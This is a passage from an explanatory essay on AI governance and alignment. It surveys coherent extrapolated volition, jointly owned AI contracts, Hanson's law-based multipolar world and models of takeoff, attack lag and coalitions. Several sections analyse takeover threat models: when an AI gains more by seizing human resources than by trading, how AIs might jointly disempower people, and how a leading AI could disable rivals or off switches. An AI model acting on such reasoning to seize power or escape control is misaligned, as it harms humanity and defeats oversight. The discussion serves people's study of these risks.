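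Such predictions become less reliable the further they go. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to track how unpredictable a person's future wishes were, how far they contradicted one another, and how hard they would be to explain to the present person. CEV would also give more weight to strong, clear preferences, so one held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about fixing these rules in advance. He regarded CEV as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace with a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all.

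A CEV system would thus have eight billion principals, none of whom could give it an order.

### Why rivals might agree to it

To show why rivals might not need to fight over the first superintelligence, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to make an AI do what they intend, and cautious enough to fear that a mistake of theirs will ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. But they can usefully advise him not to trust his present opinions, and to consult the extrapolated wishes of all humanity instead. He would give them the same advice, and each side can hope that better-informed people will agree with it.

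Yudkowsky suggested that cautious altruists with opposed beliefs might therefore have nothing to fight over. He admitted he didn't know this, but thought they could agree not to care as long as neither side knew. If he was right, two such projects could work together and spend longer on safety. The argument gives no protection against a project that simply wants power, or one whose members are certain they are right.

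Yudkowsky later restated the case in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the explanatory website Arbital. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to programming the other's figure into an AI, and neither would like an average. But both could accept an AI that worked out the mass from evidence, particularly before they knew its answer. Similarly, people who disagree about morality might agree on a method before anyone knows whom it will favour. Yudkowsky now considers CEV far too difficult for a first attempt. He would have a project use a more limited AI for a pivotal act, and agree in advance that a later AI would carry out CEV.

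Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, took a similar position in his 2022 post *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He thought a small group might have to perform a pivotal act, but that this would give it no right to decide what came afterwards, which should be left to humanity as a whole. The distinction between performing the act and deciding the future matters morally, but outsiders can't see a group's intentions, so a rival government would have to trust that people who had just overpowered everyone would then step back. Critch's complaints about secret plans for pivotal acts also apply here.

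### Is a fair method still an imposition?

Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson argued that somebody who builds an AI to combine everyone's wishes is acting on a personal preference for one way of combining them. In his analogy, a man can love Suzy or love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, but the love is his own either way. Hanson thought many people would see an attempt to build such an AI as an act of war, however generous the method.

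Yudkowsky answered that a person who splits a pie into three equal shares is acting on his own values, but is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie. This is a good reply to the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't address consent. People can see the slices of a pie and complain before anyone eats, but they can't check a prediction of what they would want after long reflection. Another commenter thought CEV would shut itself down if too many people felt strongly enough against it, but that would reassure only those who already trusted its builders to program it correctly.

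The extrapolated wishes might also be bad. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might care about fairness even after reflection. The other 80% could then vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious minds and torture them, or to exclude the 20% from future decisions. He called this a real possibility but would not write a bill of rights into the system, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Instead he considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off. The programmers could try about three versions, but if they kept rejecting outcomes until they found one they liked, they would be choosing the future themselves.

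A much smaller minority could cause trouble if the AI treated people's wishes as positions in a negotiation. In a note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital article in 2023, he credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting the problem. Suppose that if the negotiation fails, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, the value of a failed negotiation to the other 99% is roughly

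0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

Everyone else would do slightly better to give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject a random dictator as the fallback. So even when everyone's wishes count, the outcome can depend on what happens if people fail to agree.

### A shared machine that settles bets

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations that already know what they want and are deciding whether to sign a contract to own a very powerful AI together. If they can't agree on how it should behave, each may build its own, and the race will leave both with less time to make their systems safe. Joint ownership therefore has to look better to each nation than building its own AI.

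The obvious contract gives each nation's interests a fixed weight and has the machine maximise the weighted total. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this when the parties have the same beliefs. Critch showed that the contract can fail when their beliefs differ.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights will not do this, because the colour makes no difference to how much anyone enjoys the cake. It will always halve the cake if the weights are roughly equal, and always give Alice all of it if they strongly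 favour her.

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by his or her own beliefs. Critch proved that under such a policy, the weights must shift towards whoever predicts the machine's observations better. Each principal's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that he or she gave to what the machine then observed, and the new weights add up to 1.

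Suppose that two principals each start with a weight of 0.5. The first gives rain a probability of 0.8, the second gives it 0.2, and it rains. The products are

first principal: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
second principal: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Their total is 0.5, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If it had stayed dry, the weights would have been reversed. In every later decision, the machine gives the better forecaster's wishes four times as much weight as the other principal's, even if neither of them cared whether it rained.

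Both principals could accept this rule beforehand because each expects to win. Suppose that each receives a share of the benefits equal to their weight, as would happen if the value of resources rose with their logarithm. The first principal sees an 80% chance of a share of 0.8 and a 20% chance of a share of 0.2, for an expected share of 0.68. The second expects a dry day and also calculates an expected share of 0.68. Both expect more than the certain 0.5 they would each get without the bet. Their expected shares add up to more than 1 only because they disagree about the weather.

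Once it has rained, the second principal has a share of 0.2 and no longer has the chance of a larger share that made the deal attractive. Critch and Russell (2017) noted in *Servant of Many Masters*, a shorter treatment of the same result, that the contract works only if the parties will still honour it after they know who won. Suppose that the second principal could leave, build a rival system and secure 0.3. Before the rain, the deal is worth much more than 0.3 to the second principal, but afterwards it is worth only 0.2, so the second principal would gain by leaving. The first principal can foresee this and may refuse to sign.

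They could agree that nobody's weight will ever fall below 0.3. Each would then expect a share of 0.62, which is less than 0.68 but still better than 0.5. If the two made the same forecasts three days running and it rained every time, the second principal would be left with less than 2% without the floor. With it, the second principal's weight falls to 0.3 on the first day, and the machine can't settle any later bets in the winner's favour.

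The rule also has an uncomfortable moral consequence. Two companies that sign such a contract know that they are gambling, but if the rule were applied to eight billion people, some people's welfare would count for less because they had been wrong about the weather, perhaps because they lacked good schools or data. A government with better satellites could gain influence over the machine's aims as well as its forecasts. Critch himself found it "a little counterintuitive" to reward good predictions this way. His proof assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, a government that knew its rival had better information would probably revise its own forecast, which would make the bets smaller.

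Critch also noted that principals might misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do alone, and that the theorem does not determine the starting weights, since a machine that serves one nation and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal too. The nations would have to bargain over the weights, and as in Cederborg's example, the terms would depend on what happens without a deal. The nation with less to fear from a breakdown would be in a stronger position.

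### Living together without agreeing

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on people's wishes converging, at least in part. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo and colleagues doubt that this would happen. They reject the assumption that rational people would agree on a single morality if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions, and they treat lasting disagreement as normal.

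Leibo and colleagues argue that people live together by following conventions about what is appropriate in a particular setting. Two neighbours can keep the same quiet hours on a Sunday, one out of religious duty and the other because he likes to sleep, without having to persuade each other. When most people follow such conventions, they have fewer conflicts and settle them sooner, which leaves more energy for invention. Leibo and colleagues compare this kind of society to a quilt of mismatched patches held together by stitching. They think an AI should learn the norms of the community it works in, and that developers should stop looking for one set of values to give every AI.

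Part of this objection does not apply to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because the AI is supposed to act only on wishes that cohere. In a remark quoted in GreaterWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky wrote that where people's wishes would settle on several different outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". For example, if nearly everyone would want an AI not to kill them but people would never agree on pizza toppings, a CEV system should prevent the killing but not choose the toppings.

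The rest of the objection is that people can't argue with a prediction of their own future opinions, whereas they can change a shared convention by arguing about it, breaking it or moving to a place with a different one. Yudkowsky even guessed that the AI would harm humanity by debating with people or showing them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their philosophies for themselves. Someone who disliked the result would therefore have no explanation to examine or official to persuade.

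But conventions alone won't be enough. Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists, because they think the methods by which communities learn, adapt and resolve conflicts have to be sound whatever the local norms are. Somebody must also decide when other communities should have a say in a local norm. If one community lets its members engineer deadly viruses, the others can't treat this as just a local difference. The same question arises when a community forbids its members to leave. Many conventions have also lasted because powerful people imposed them on weaker ones, so a rule may be unfair even if a society lives peacefully by it.

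Some shared rules would therefore need enforcement everywhere, especially if superintelligence gave small groups the means to destroy large ones. With enough enforcement, these rules would form a singleton, which Bostrom allowed could be based on a moral code and have no ruler. This would still require much less agreement than CEV, because people can agree to forbid a few disasters without agreeing on what the future should be like.

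### Who can leave, and who can switch it off

How much power the owners keep largely determines whether joint ownership avoids the objections to a singleton. Critch and Russell gave modest examples: an office assistant that a whole team controls, a family's household robots, and a security system that several companies or nations share. The owners could stop using any of these and carry on, so none is a singleton. If two rival states gave a joint superintelligence control of their armies and factories, they would create a singleton, however fairly it weighed their interests.

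Such a system could protect people from a small clique that wanted to use it for its own ends. But Bostrom's worry about relying on one system would remain, since a mistake in the weights or in the extrapolation would affect everyone. Critch and Russell's mathematics covers principals who choose a policy once, at the start. They wrote that later work should deal with principals who keep some active control.

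A right to leave would be the most direct form of control. If an unhappy principal can leave and keep a working AI, the shared system does not rule the world. But the principals then can't rely on one another to accept their losses, and the race they hoped to avoid may start again. If the shared system can stop anyone from leaving, the contract will hold, but the principals will have created a system that rules over them.

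An off switch involves a similar choice. Critch and Krueger's research directions include "shareable execution control", by which several parties would jointly decide whether a system may run. If any one of ten owners can stop the system, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that it stops that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each owner could also threaten to stop it to get concessions. If stopping it takes a majority, the system will run more dependably, but an owner in the minority couldn't stop the others from using it against them. A government that expected to be in that position would have good reason to keep an AI of its own.

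## Many AI systems under law and a balance of power

If governments and companies each had their own AI, people would live among many powerful systems with different aims. Hanson has long argued that they could do so safely, even if most of the AIs didn't care about them. In 2009 he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill, with no values of their own. Around the same time, two dozen experts at a workshop said they would accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked the law.

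### Choosing robots as a retiree chooses a country

Hanson asked readers to imagine having to choose a new country to live in. They would want a place where they could earn money from their skills, buy good things cheaply and be safe from theft and violence. Few would look for a place where everyone was stupid and sickly, or choose by comparing answers to a survey of values. For the same reasons, he argued, people should want robots to be as capable as possible, provided the robots obey the law.

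Hanson thought that once robots became vastly more capable than people, humans would have few skills left to sell and would be like retirees choosing where to live on their savings. Retirees mainly need the locals to respect their property. He thought robots would respect human property if they kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves. That world would be so rich that even a modest income should buy a comfortable life.

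Hanson developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had written that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. Hanson saw in this only three familiar reasons for fearing foreigners. One is that our ancestors' ways of keeping peace worked only among people they knew, but Hanson argued that trade, contracts and treaties now work between people who have little in common. Another is that richer outsiders may outbid locals for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. This is worse when the outsiders have the same tastes, so people might do better with robots that have different ones, such as a preference for mountains.

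The remaining fear, of war and theft, is the serious one. Hanson argued that countries avoid war mostly through commitments and monitoring, and much less through sympathy. He advised people to live among robots, so that many alliances would include both, and to let the same institutions settle everyone's disputes. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he compared this approach with Chalmers's ideal, an AI that provably has benign values and will pass them on to every system it builds. Hanson thought Chalmers's ideal would require strict control over all later generations. To him, it seemed easier and safer for each generation to pay the next, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

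Another writer defended the preference for law on the grounds that people can check whether someone obeys it. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but can hardly tell whether its break policy is the best one by the public's values. A superhuman AI's values would be even harder to judge, and nearly everyone would have to take its builder's word for them. The writer accepted that values would matter most if one AI quickly came to control everything. The case for law therefore depends on Hanson's forecast that no single system will get that far ahead.

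One of Hanson's readers pointed out that if engineers can make robots want to obey the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. Law is an alternative to good values only if it also restrains robots that would rather break it, and to be restrained, those robots must stand to lose more than they gain by breaking it.

### Trading with people or taking everything

Yudkowsky doubts that an indifferent AI would trade with people if it could gain more by taking what they have. In his 2008 example, the AI could get 10 units by trading or 1,000 by taking everything, so it would take everything. Economists often answer such worries with the law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

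*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows how both claims can be true. Suppose a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI seized the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

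In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argued against the hope that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because space has so much more to offer. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. People could offer something in exchange for their sunlight, but they would have to produce more with it than a superintelligence could. Yudkowsky added that comparative advantage assumes every worker goes on existing. It didn't save horses from the glue factory after cars arrived, because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

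The comparison of 10 with 1,000 leaves out the risk of failure. If an AI that attacks and fails ends up with nothing, and p is its chance of success, then attacking is worth more than trading when

p × 1,000 > 10,

or when p is above 1%. This is hardly reassuring. But suppose that the AI has already grown rich under the law and owns 500 of the 1,000 units. It would then need a chance above 50%. One of Yudkowsky's critics expected something like this. The critic argued that AIs, unlike horses, can make contracts and will start out inside an existing system of law, so they could get rich by selling their work without having to overthrow anything.

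However, wealth won't restrain an AI that is sure to win. *But why would the AI kill us?* describes another reason an AI may have to attack. People who are no threat themselves might still build a second superintelligence that is a threat, and getting rid of them could be easier than defending against whatever they build next. Human courts could do little about this. If anything kept an attack's chance of success low, it would probably be the other AIs.

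### Giving AIs something to lose

Some legal scholars want to change the law so that AIs have more reason to obey it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does. They propose giving AIs the basic private rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals over time, and either side would lose the benefits of future deals if it attacked the other.

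To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose peace also allows trade worth 1 a year to each side, for an expected ten years. Peace is then worth 13 to each, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

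The result also depends on people having something to sell. If trade were worth only 0.1 a year to the AIs, peace would be worth 4 to them, and they would again gain more by attacking. The value of trade could easily fall that low once machines did every job better and more cheaply than people.

A different argument for property rights is meant to hold despite this. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* describes the security of property as a convention that holds because everyone expects everyone else to keep it. The convention doesn't require affection, shared values, equal power or even trade. Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues that if AIs seized the wealth of people who no longer worked, they would weaken the rule that protected their own wealth from other AIs. Asked for a summary in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan 2026), he presented such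 rights as a way to reduce the risk of a violent robot revolution.

Assadi's evidence includes hunter-gatherers who ridiculed and shunned skilled hunters for not sharing enough, and occasionally ambushed and murdered them. Every large modern society tolerates more inequality than any such group does. Respect for a rich stranger's property therefore doesn't seem to be a human instinct, and AIs might adopt the convention without human feelings. But they would also need to believe that taking from humans would endanger the AIs themselves, and they might instead settle on a rule that protected only AIs.

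### Rival powers can agree on a victim

One participant in a later discussion of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate thought there might well be several competing groups of AIs, but expected them to disempower humans together anyway. European empires fought one another constantly, as did conquistadors on the same expedition, yet they still dispossessed the people they found. To those people, the result looked much as it would have under a single conqueror. Yudkowsky adds that peaceful trade with Native Americans would not always have made Europeans more money, because the land was sometimes worth more to them than its inhabitants' labour.

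*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* makes a similar comparison while granting Hanson's whole economic forecast. It argues that even if AI progress is slow and shared by many organisations, and the world grows richer in peace, keeping biological humans alive will become a less and less profitable use of resources. Nomads were in much the same position when farming peoples displaced them by force.

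These cases count against Assadi's claim that an attack on anyone's property threatens everyone's. Settlers taking land in Virginia did not make a London merchant's house less secure. But Europeans and Native Americans mostly lived under separate laws, whereas Hanson wants people and robots to share one system, in which people would also be the oldest owners. This difference should help, although a court ruling does little unless somebody enforces it. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that the laws of Georgia had no force on Cherokee land, and six years later American soldiers drove most of the Cherokee out.

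The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a similar doubt about Hanson. He takes seriously Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien "other", but finds the reassuring part of Hanson's argument "under-argued". He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that the AIs will have roughly human values. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that legal and social incentives will still protect people once AIs have most of the hard power.

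A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by pointing out that clever people could probably defeat everybody else if they united, but they don't because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. AIs might likewise fight on different sides, with human allies on each. Another reader replied that unless many of the AIs were reliably on humanity's side, the outcome for people could be much the same. The colonial comparison supports this reply, since each European power took what territory it could reach without needing a common plan.

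### Several chances to get it right

More recent supporters of a world with many AIs usually accept that AI is dangerous and that its values matter, but they argue that mistakes are easier to recover from in such a world. In January 2026 Millidge compared "AI monotheism", in which one system ends up controlling everything, with "AI polytheism", in which many systems of roughly similar power compete and cooperate for a long time. Under monotheism, the builders of the ruling AI have one attempt at giving it good values. Under polytheism, if the first powerful AI turns out badly, its successors will probably overtake it, and their builders can learn from what went wrong.

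Millidge thinks people have hardly ever solved a difficult problem without this kind of feedback. He writes that safety researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if asked to align GPT-4 without having seen it or anything like it. But after a few years of trial and error on earlier systems, developers had methods that worked reasonably well.

A world of many AIs should also give developers less reason to race. A company that finishes some months late loses part of the market, but its rival doesn't gain permanent control of the world. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), an essay by Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, adds that if one project seems likely to take over, rival nuclear powers may attack first. The essay also warns that a single ruling organisation would attract ruthless people who wanted to run it, offer attackers one target, and have fewer outsiders testing its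 systems for deception.

This advantage depends on what developers believe, because a company that thinks the winner will take everything will race anyway. Millidge points out that someone who fears a singleton has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because a close second place leaves the leader less time to take control. He also thinks that stronger defences against a bad AI would stop a good one from disabling its dangerous competitors. Work on safety could therefore make a world of many AIs more likely, whether or not that world is safer.

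The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many superintelligences would be safer than one. In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, they suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this would give people better prospects.

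Whether many AIs would be safer than one depends on how much a friendly minority can achieve. If a tenth of the AIs can secure a tenth of the world's resources for people, humanity will do very well, but the minority may not help at all if the other nine-tenths can kill everyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. They allow that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI.

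### Attack, defence and lag

Most of the draft asks when the first powerful AI could actually disable the second. Both must first go through a takeoff, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define as ending when an AI pursues its goals independently and can start to prepare an attack or a defence. Their simplest model then needs three lengths of time:

- the *attack time*, A, which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack
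- the *defence time*, D, which the second AI needs to prepare a defence
- the *lag*, L, by which the second AI's takeoff starts after the leader's.

If a takeoff lasts T, the leader can attack at time T + A, and the second AI's defence is ready at L + T + D. The leader wins if

A < L + D.

The length of the takeoff, T, appears on both sides and cancels out, which is surprising because it is central to Bostrom's argument. It cancels because the model assumes that both takeoffs last equally long and that an attack succeeds if and only if the defence is unfinished. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the length would matter if an attack's success depended on how much more capable the leader had become.

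A defender that starts late must still finish its defence before the leader can attack. If a defence takes about 3 days, a leader that is about 60 days ahead and can attack in about 6 will almost certainly win. If the leader is only about 15 days ahead and needs about 30 to attack, its chance of winning is about 0.3%, given the modest uncertainty that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in each figure. Scarcer resources can also let the defender win. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader just wins, because its attack is ready at 100 and the defence at 101. If a shortage of computers makes attack and defence both take half as long again, the attack is ready at 150 and the defence at 126. Slowing both sides down helps the one that is behind because the lag doesn't grow.

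The leader also has to want to attack. It will be more reluctant if it would lose valuable trade by failing, or if it doesn't know how strong its rivals are. An AI that isn't sure it is the leader has even more reason for caution, because while it prepares an attack, a rival may already be about to attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AIs uncertain of their position. This would be hard to combine with the openness that Hanson and Drexler recommend for preventing wars, since a state that lets others inspect its projects also helps them work out who is ahead.

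### Coalitions against a would-be ruler

If there are more than two AIs, one that wants to rule has to beat all the others. If it has a 90% chance against each opponent and these chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of beating five and a 35% chance of beating ten. The opponents can also join forces. Millidge gives the example of the strategy game *Civilization*, where a player who gets slightly ahead of computer opponents can usually turn that lead into more land, more science and then total victory. Human opponents see this coming and form an alliance against the leader. A power with 30% of the world's strength could defeat any one of seven rivals with 10% each, but not all seven together. Millidge thinks this could preserve a balance among AIs for a long time, unless one of them could grow extremely fast before its rivals had time to catch up.

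Such an alliance protects its members, which may not include people. Millidge mentions that the AIs could end a damaging stalemate by agreeing to divide the universe in proportion to their power. Even this peaceful settlement would give people very little if they had very little power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful, because small states often gain influence by joining alliances. One of Duettmann's readers thought that people might decide a conflict between two superintelligences by choosing a side. People with 1% of the world's power could do so if the superintelligences had 49.5% each, but not if the split were 60% and 39%.

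People would also need a way to hold their allies to a bargain. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky complained that tidy economic logic would imply that there are never any wars, since both sides could always do better by not fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons, taken from the political scientist James Fearon, why rational parties may fight anyway. Each side may hide its strength, and neither may be able to trust the other to keep a promise. An AI that gives something up to a stronger one gains nothing if the stronger one can still attack the next day, and the same is true of people who make a deal with a much stronger AI.

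### More projects, more chances of disaster

Many people who want fewer AI projects have a more basic worry, that each new project is another chance to build a bad AI. In an online exchange about how many projects there should be, one critic compared building a powerful AI to drawing a ball from an urn of good and bad AIs, where one bad ball may be enough to kill everyone. The critic thought attack had the advantage over defence, because people die easily and would give up a great deal to save their families from a credible threat. A good AI that arrived three months before a bad one might therefore not help much. The critic wanted a few carefully controlled draws, with the first good AIs helping to make later ones safer.

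Suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of producing an AI that tries to take over. With n projects, the chance of at least one such AI is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for ten projects. If any takeover attempt would be fatal, ten projects are about eight times as dangerous as one.

Now suppose that the other AIs and their owners can contain nine out of ten attempts. Each project then has only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the total for all ten is

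1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

This is about the same as the 5% risk from a single project with no others to contain it. If the others could contain 99 failures in 100, ten projects would carry a risk of only about 0.5%. If they could contain half, the risk would be 22%. The risk therefore depends on how many failures are contained as well as on the number of projects. As a rough rule, ten projects are safer than one only if fewer than a tenth of failures escape containment, and fifty are safer only if fewer than a fiftieth do.

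Containment in turn depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how hard attack is compared with defence at a given level of technology. Millidge points out that societies contain many criminals and some psychopaths but stay mostly safe because the cooperative majority can restrain them. This works when one bad actor can do only limited damage. It would not protect against a single AI that could release an unstoppable disease, even if every other AI were friendly.

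The calculation also assumes that projects fail independently. If every company used the same training method, they might all fail for the same reason. The chance of at least one failure would then stay near 5% however many projects there were, but if it happened, no sound AI would be left to contain the others. Ten copies of one design would therefore provide few of the benefits of ten projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see a separate advantage in variety, since one attacker would find it harder to defeat AIs with different vulnerabilities, but they warn that such AIs might also be harder to align by the same method. They are also wary of adding projects, which would shorten the leader's head start but make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AIs at all, or to detect and disable them in time.

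A single project might also take more care than any of ten competitors. If extra time let it cut its own risk from 5% to 1%, the ten would have to contain about 98% of their failures to match it. On the other hand, one participant in the exchange argued that a single good project could improve all the others, for example by finding and sharing a reliable way to align AI, or by proving that safe development was commercially possible. This participant expected the benefit to outweigh the danger of one bad project for the next few years, but perhaps not once AIs could design weapons able to end the world. After further discussion, the participant still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

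Theft raises similar problems. The critic supposed that a hacker had a 50% chance of stealing an AI from a single central project, but only a 33% chance against each of three separate projects. The hacker would have a 70% chance of stealing at least one AI from the three projects.

### Building for containment

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* proposes several technologies that could make a world of many AIs safer. One is software made of isolated parts. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, lets a component use a region of memory only if it has explicit permission, and mathematical proofs show that the isolation holds. An attacker who takes over one component gains access only to what that component needed for its job. Systems that used seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency. Better security lengthens the attack time in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's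 model, and it also shortens the defence time if engineers put it in place beforehand.

Duettmann also suggests that personal AIs could help people cooperate by finding useful deals for their owners, negotiating the terms and checking that the other side keeps them. People often don't bother with these steps now because they are too slow and expensive. Programs that can read each other's code might make promises that humans cannot, because each could check in advance what the other would do. This would help with Fearon's problem of broken promises, but it could also help AIs make firm agreements with one another that leave people out, since humans can't open their own minds for inspection and would struggle to follow a superintelligence's code.

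### What competition might wear away

Millidge himself worries that good containment wouldn't be enough. Even if most AIs began by caring about people, those that spent resources on human welfare might fall behind those that spent everything on growth. He adds that this concern for people could also fade more slowly without any such disadvantage, because AIs will keep learning and influencing one another. If their values drift at random, nearly all the possible changes would make them care less about humans.

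How quickly selfish AIs outgrow kind ones depends on how much looking after people slows growth. If two groups of AIs start out equal and the kind group grows 1% more slowly, it will have doubled 99 times when the selfish group has doubled 100 times, and will still be half as large. No physical economy could double that many times, so growth would probably stop long before such a small difference mattered much. If the kind group grew 10% more slowly, it would be an eighth as large after the selfish group had doubled only 30 times. The slowdown could be tiny, because by Yudkowsky's own figures the bodies of everyone alive run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

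The calculation is less comforting when a small advantage can win everything. In Hanson's model of colonists racing between the stars, a ship that arrives slightly late gets nothing. In a war, a side that devotes 1% of its resources to civilians may lose to one that devotes none. Under such conditions, AIs could remain kind only if they limited their competition, for example by requiring every AI to contribute the same share of its resources to human welfare.

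Hanson is less troubled by changing values, because he expects human values to change enormously even without AI. He thinks they have done so throughout history, mostly through competition and chance, and that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by ours. Carlsmith replies that if our descendants' world would seem worthless to us even after careful reflection, people who care about the future have a reason to want more control over it. He is somewhat uncomfortable with controlling later generations' values, and thinks people should take that discomfort seriously with AIs too. The legal system Hanson proposes is designed to keep today's people safe and comfortable among creatures unlike themselves, but it leaves open what those creatures will eventually do with the rest of the universe.

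## Can one developer pull far enough ahead?

Hanson's shared legal system and Millidge's coalitions would protect people only if no single AI project could defeat all the others. A project's ability to do that depends largely on how quickly its AI improves and how far behind its nearest rival is.

### The lead and the doubling time

Millidge's condition for a runaway leader compares these two quantities. While the AI improves itself, its capability must double in much less time than the nearest rival needs to catch up. If the lead is L and the doubling time is d, the leader's advantage is

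A = 2^(L/d).

Suppose one developer leads its rival by three months. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is only 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if capability doubles every week, about 8,000 times.

Millidge doubts the doublings will be so fast. In Yudkowsky's early scenarios, an AI would think at roughly the speed of a computer processor, but today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and a new one commonly takes three to six months to train. A developer with a three-month lead might not finish one round of retraining before its rival began the same round. Improvements to the tools and instructions around a model don't require retraining, so they could come faster.

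Millidge adds that the leader has to turn its advantage into control before rivals catch up. It probably couldn't win elections or buy up most of the world's chips within a few months. Sabotaging its rivals' computers might be quick enough if their defences were weak.

Growth rates from early 2025 give a rough idea of what a three-month lead was worth then. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods tripled the effectiveness of that computation each year, and improvements made after training tripled it again. Together these were equivalent to increasing computation more than 30-fold a year, so a three-month lead was equivalent to having about 2.3 times as much computation. By the same measure, the four years of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 were equivalent to a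 roughly ten-million-fold increase. Measured in doublings, the lead is about a twentieth of that progress, and it would be a tenth if the pace doubled. An advantage of that size could win customers, but it seems far too small to conquer the world with.

### What the earlier debates got right

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten recounts what Hanson and Yudkowsky expected in 2008. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people's inventions building on one another for decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

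Large general models don't closely match what either Hanson or Yudkowsky described. Alexander considers Hanson's position less relevant now that machine learning has advanced much faster than the brain copying Hanson expected to come first. Companies have built enormous networks that nobody fully understands, rather than the hand-written program Yudkowsky envisioned, and have improved them over several years while their competitors could see the progress.

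Hanson has been more accurate so far about who would gain, because several companies have reached similar levels of ability by similar methods. Yudkowsky was closer on what the technology would be like, since a single network has very general abilities and AI has become an important cause of its own progress.

Christiano took over the gradual side of the argument and debated Yudkowsky in late 2021. He predicted that world output would double within four years (about 19% annual growth) before it first doubled within one (100%). At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years. Christiano reasoned that if people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already be useful. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

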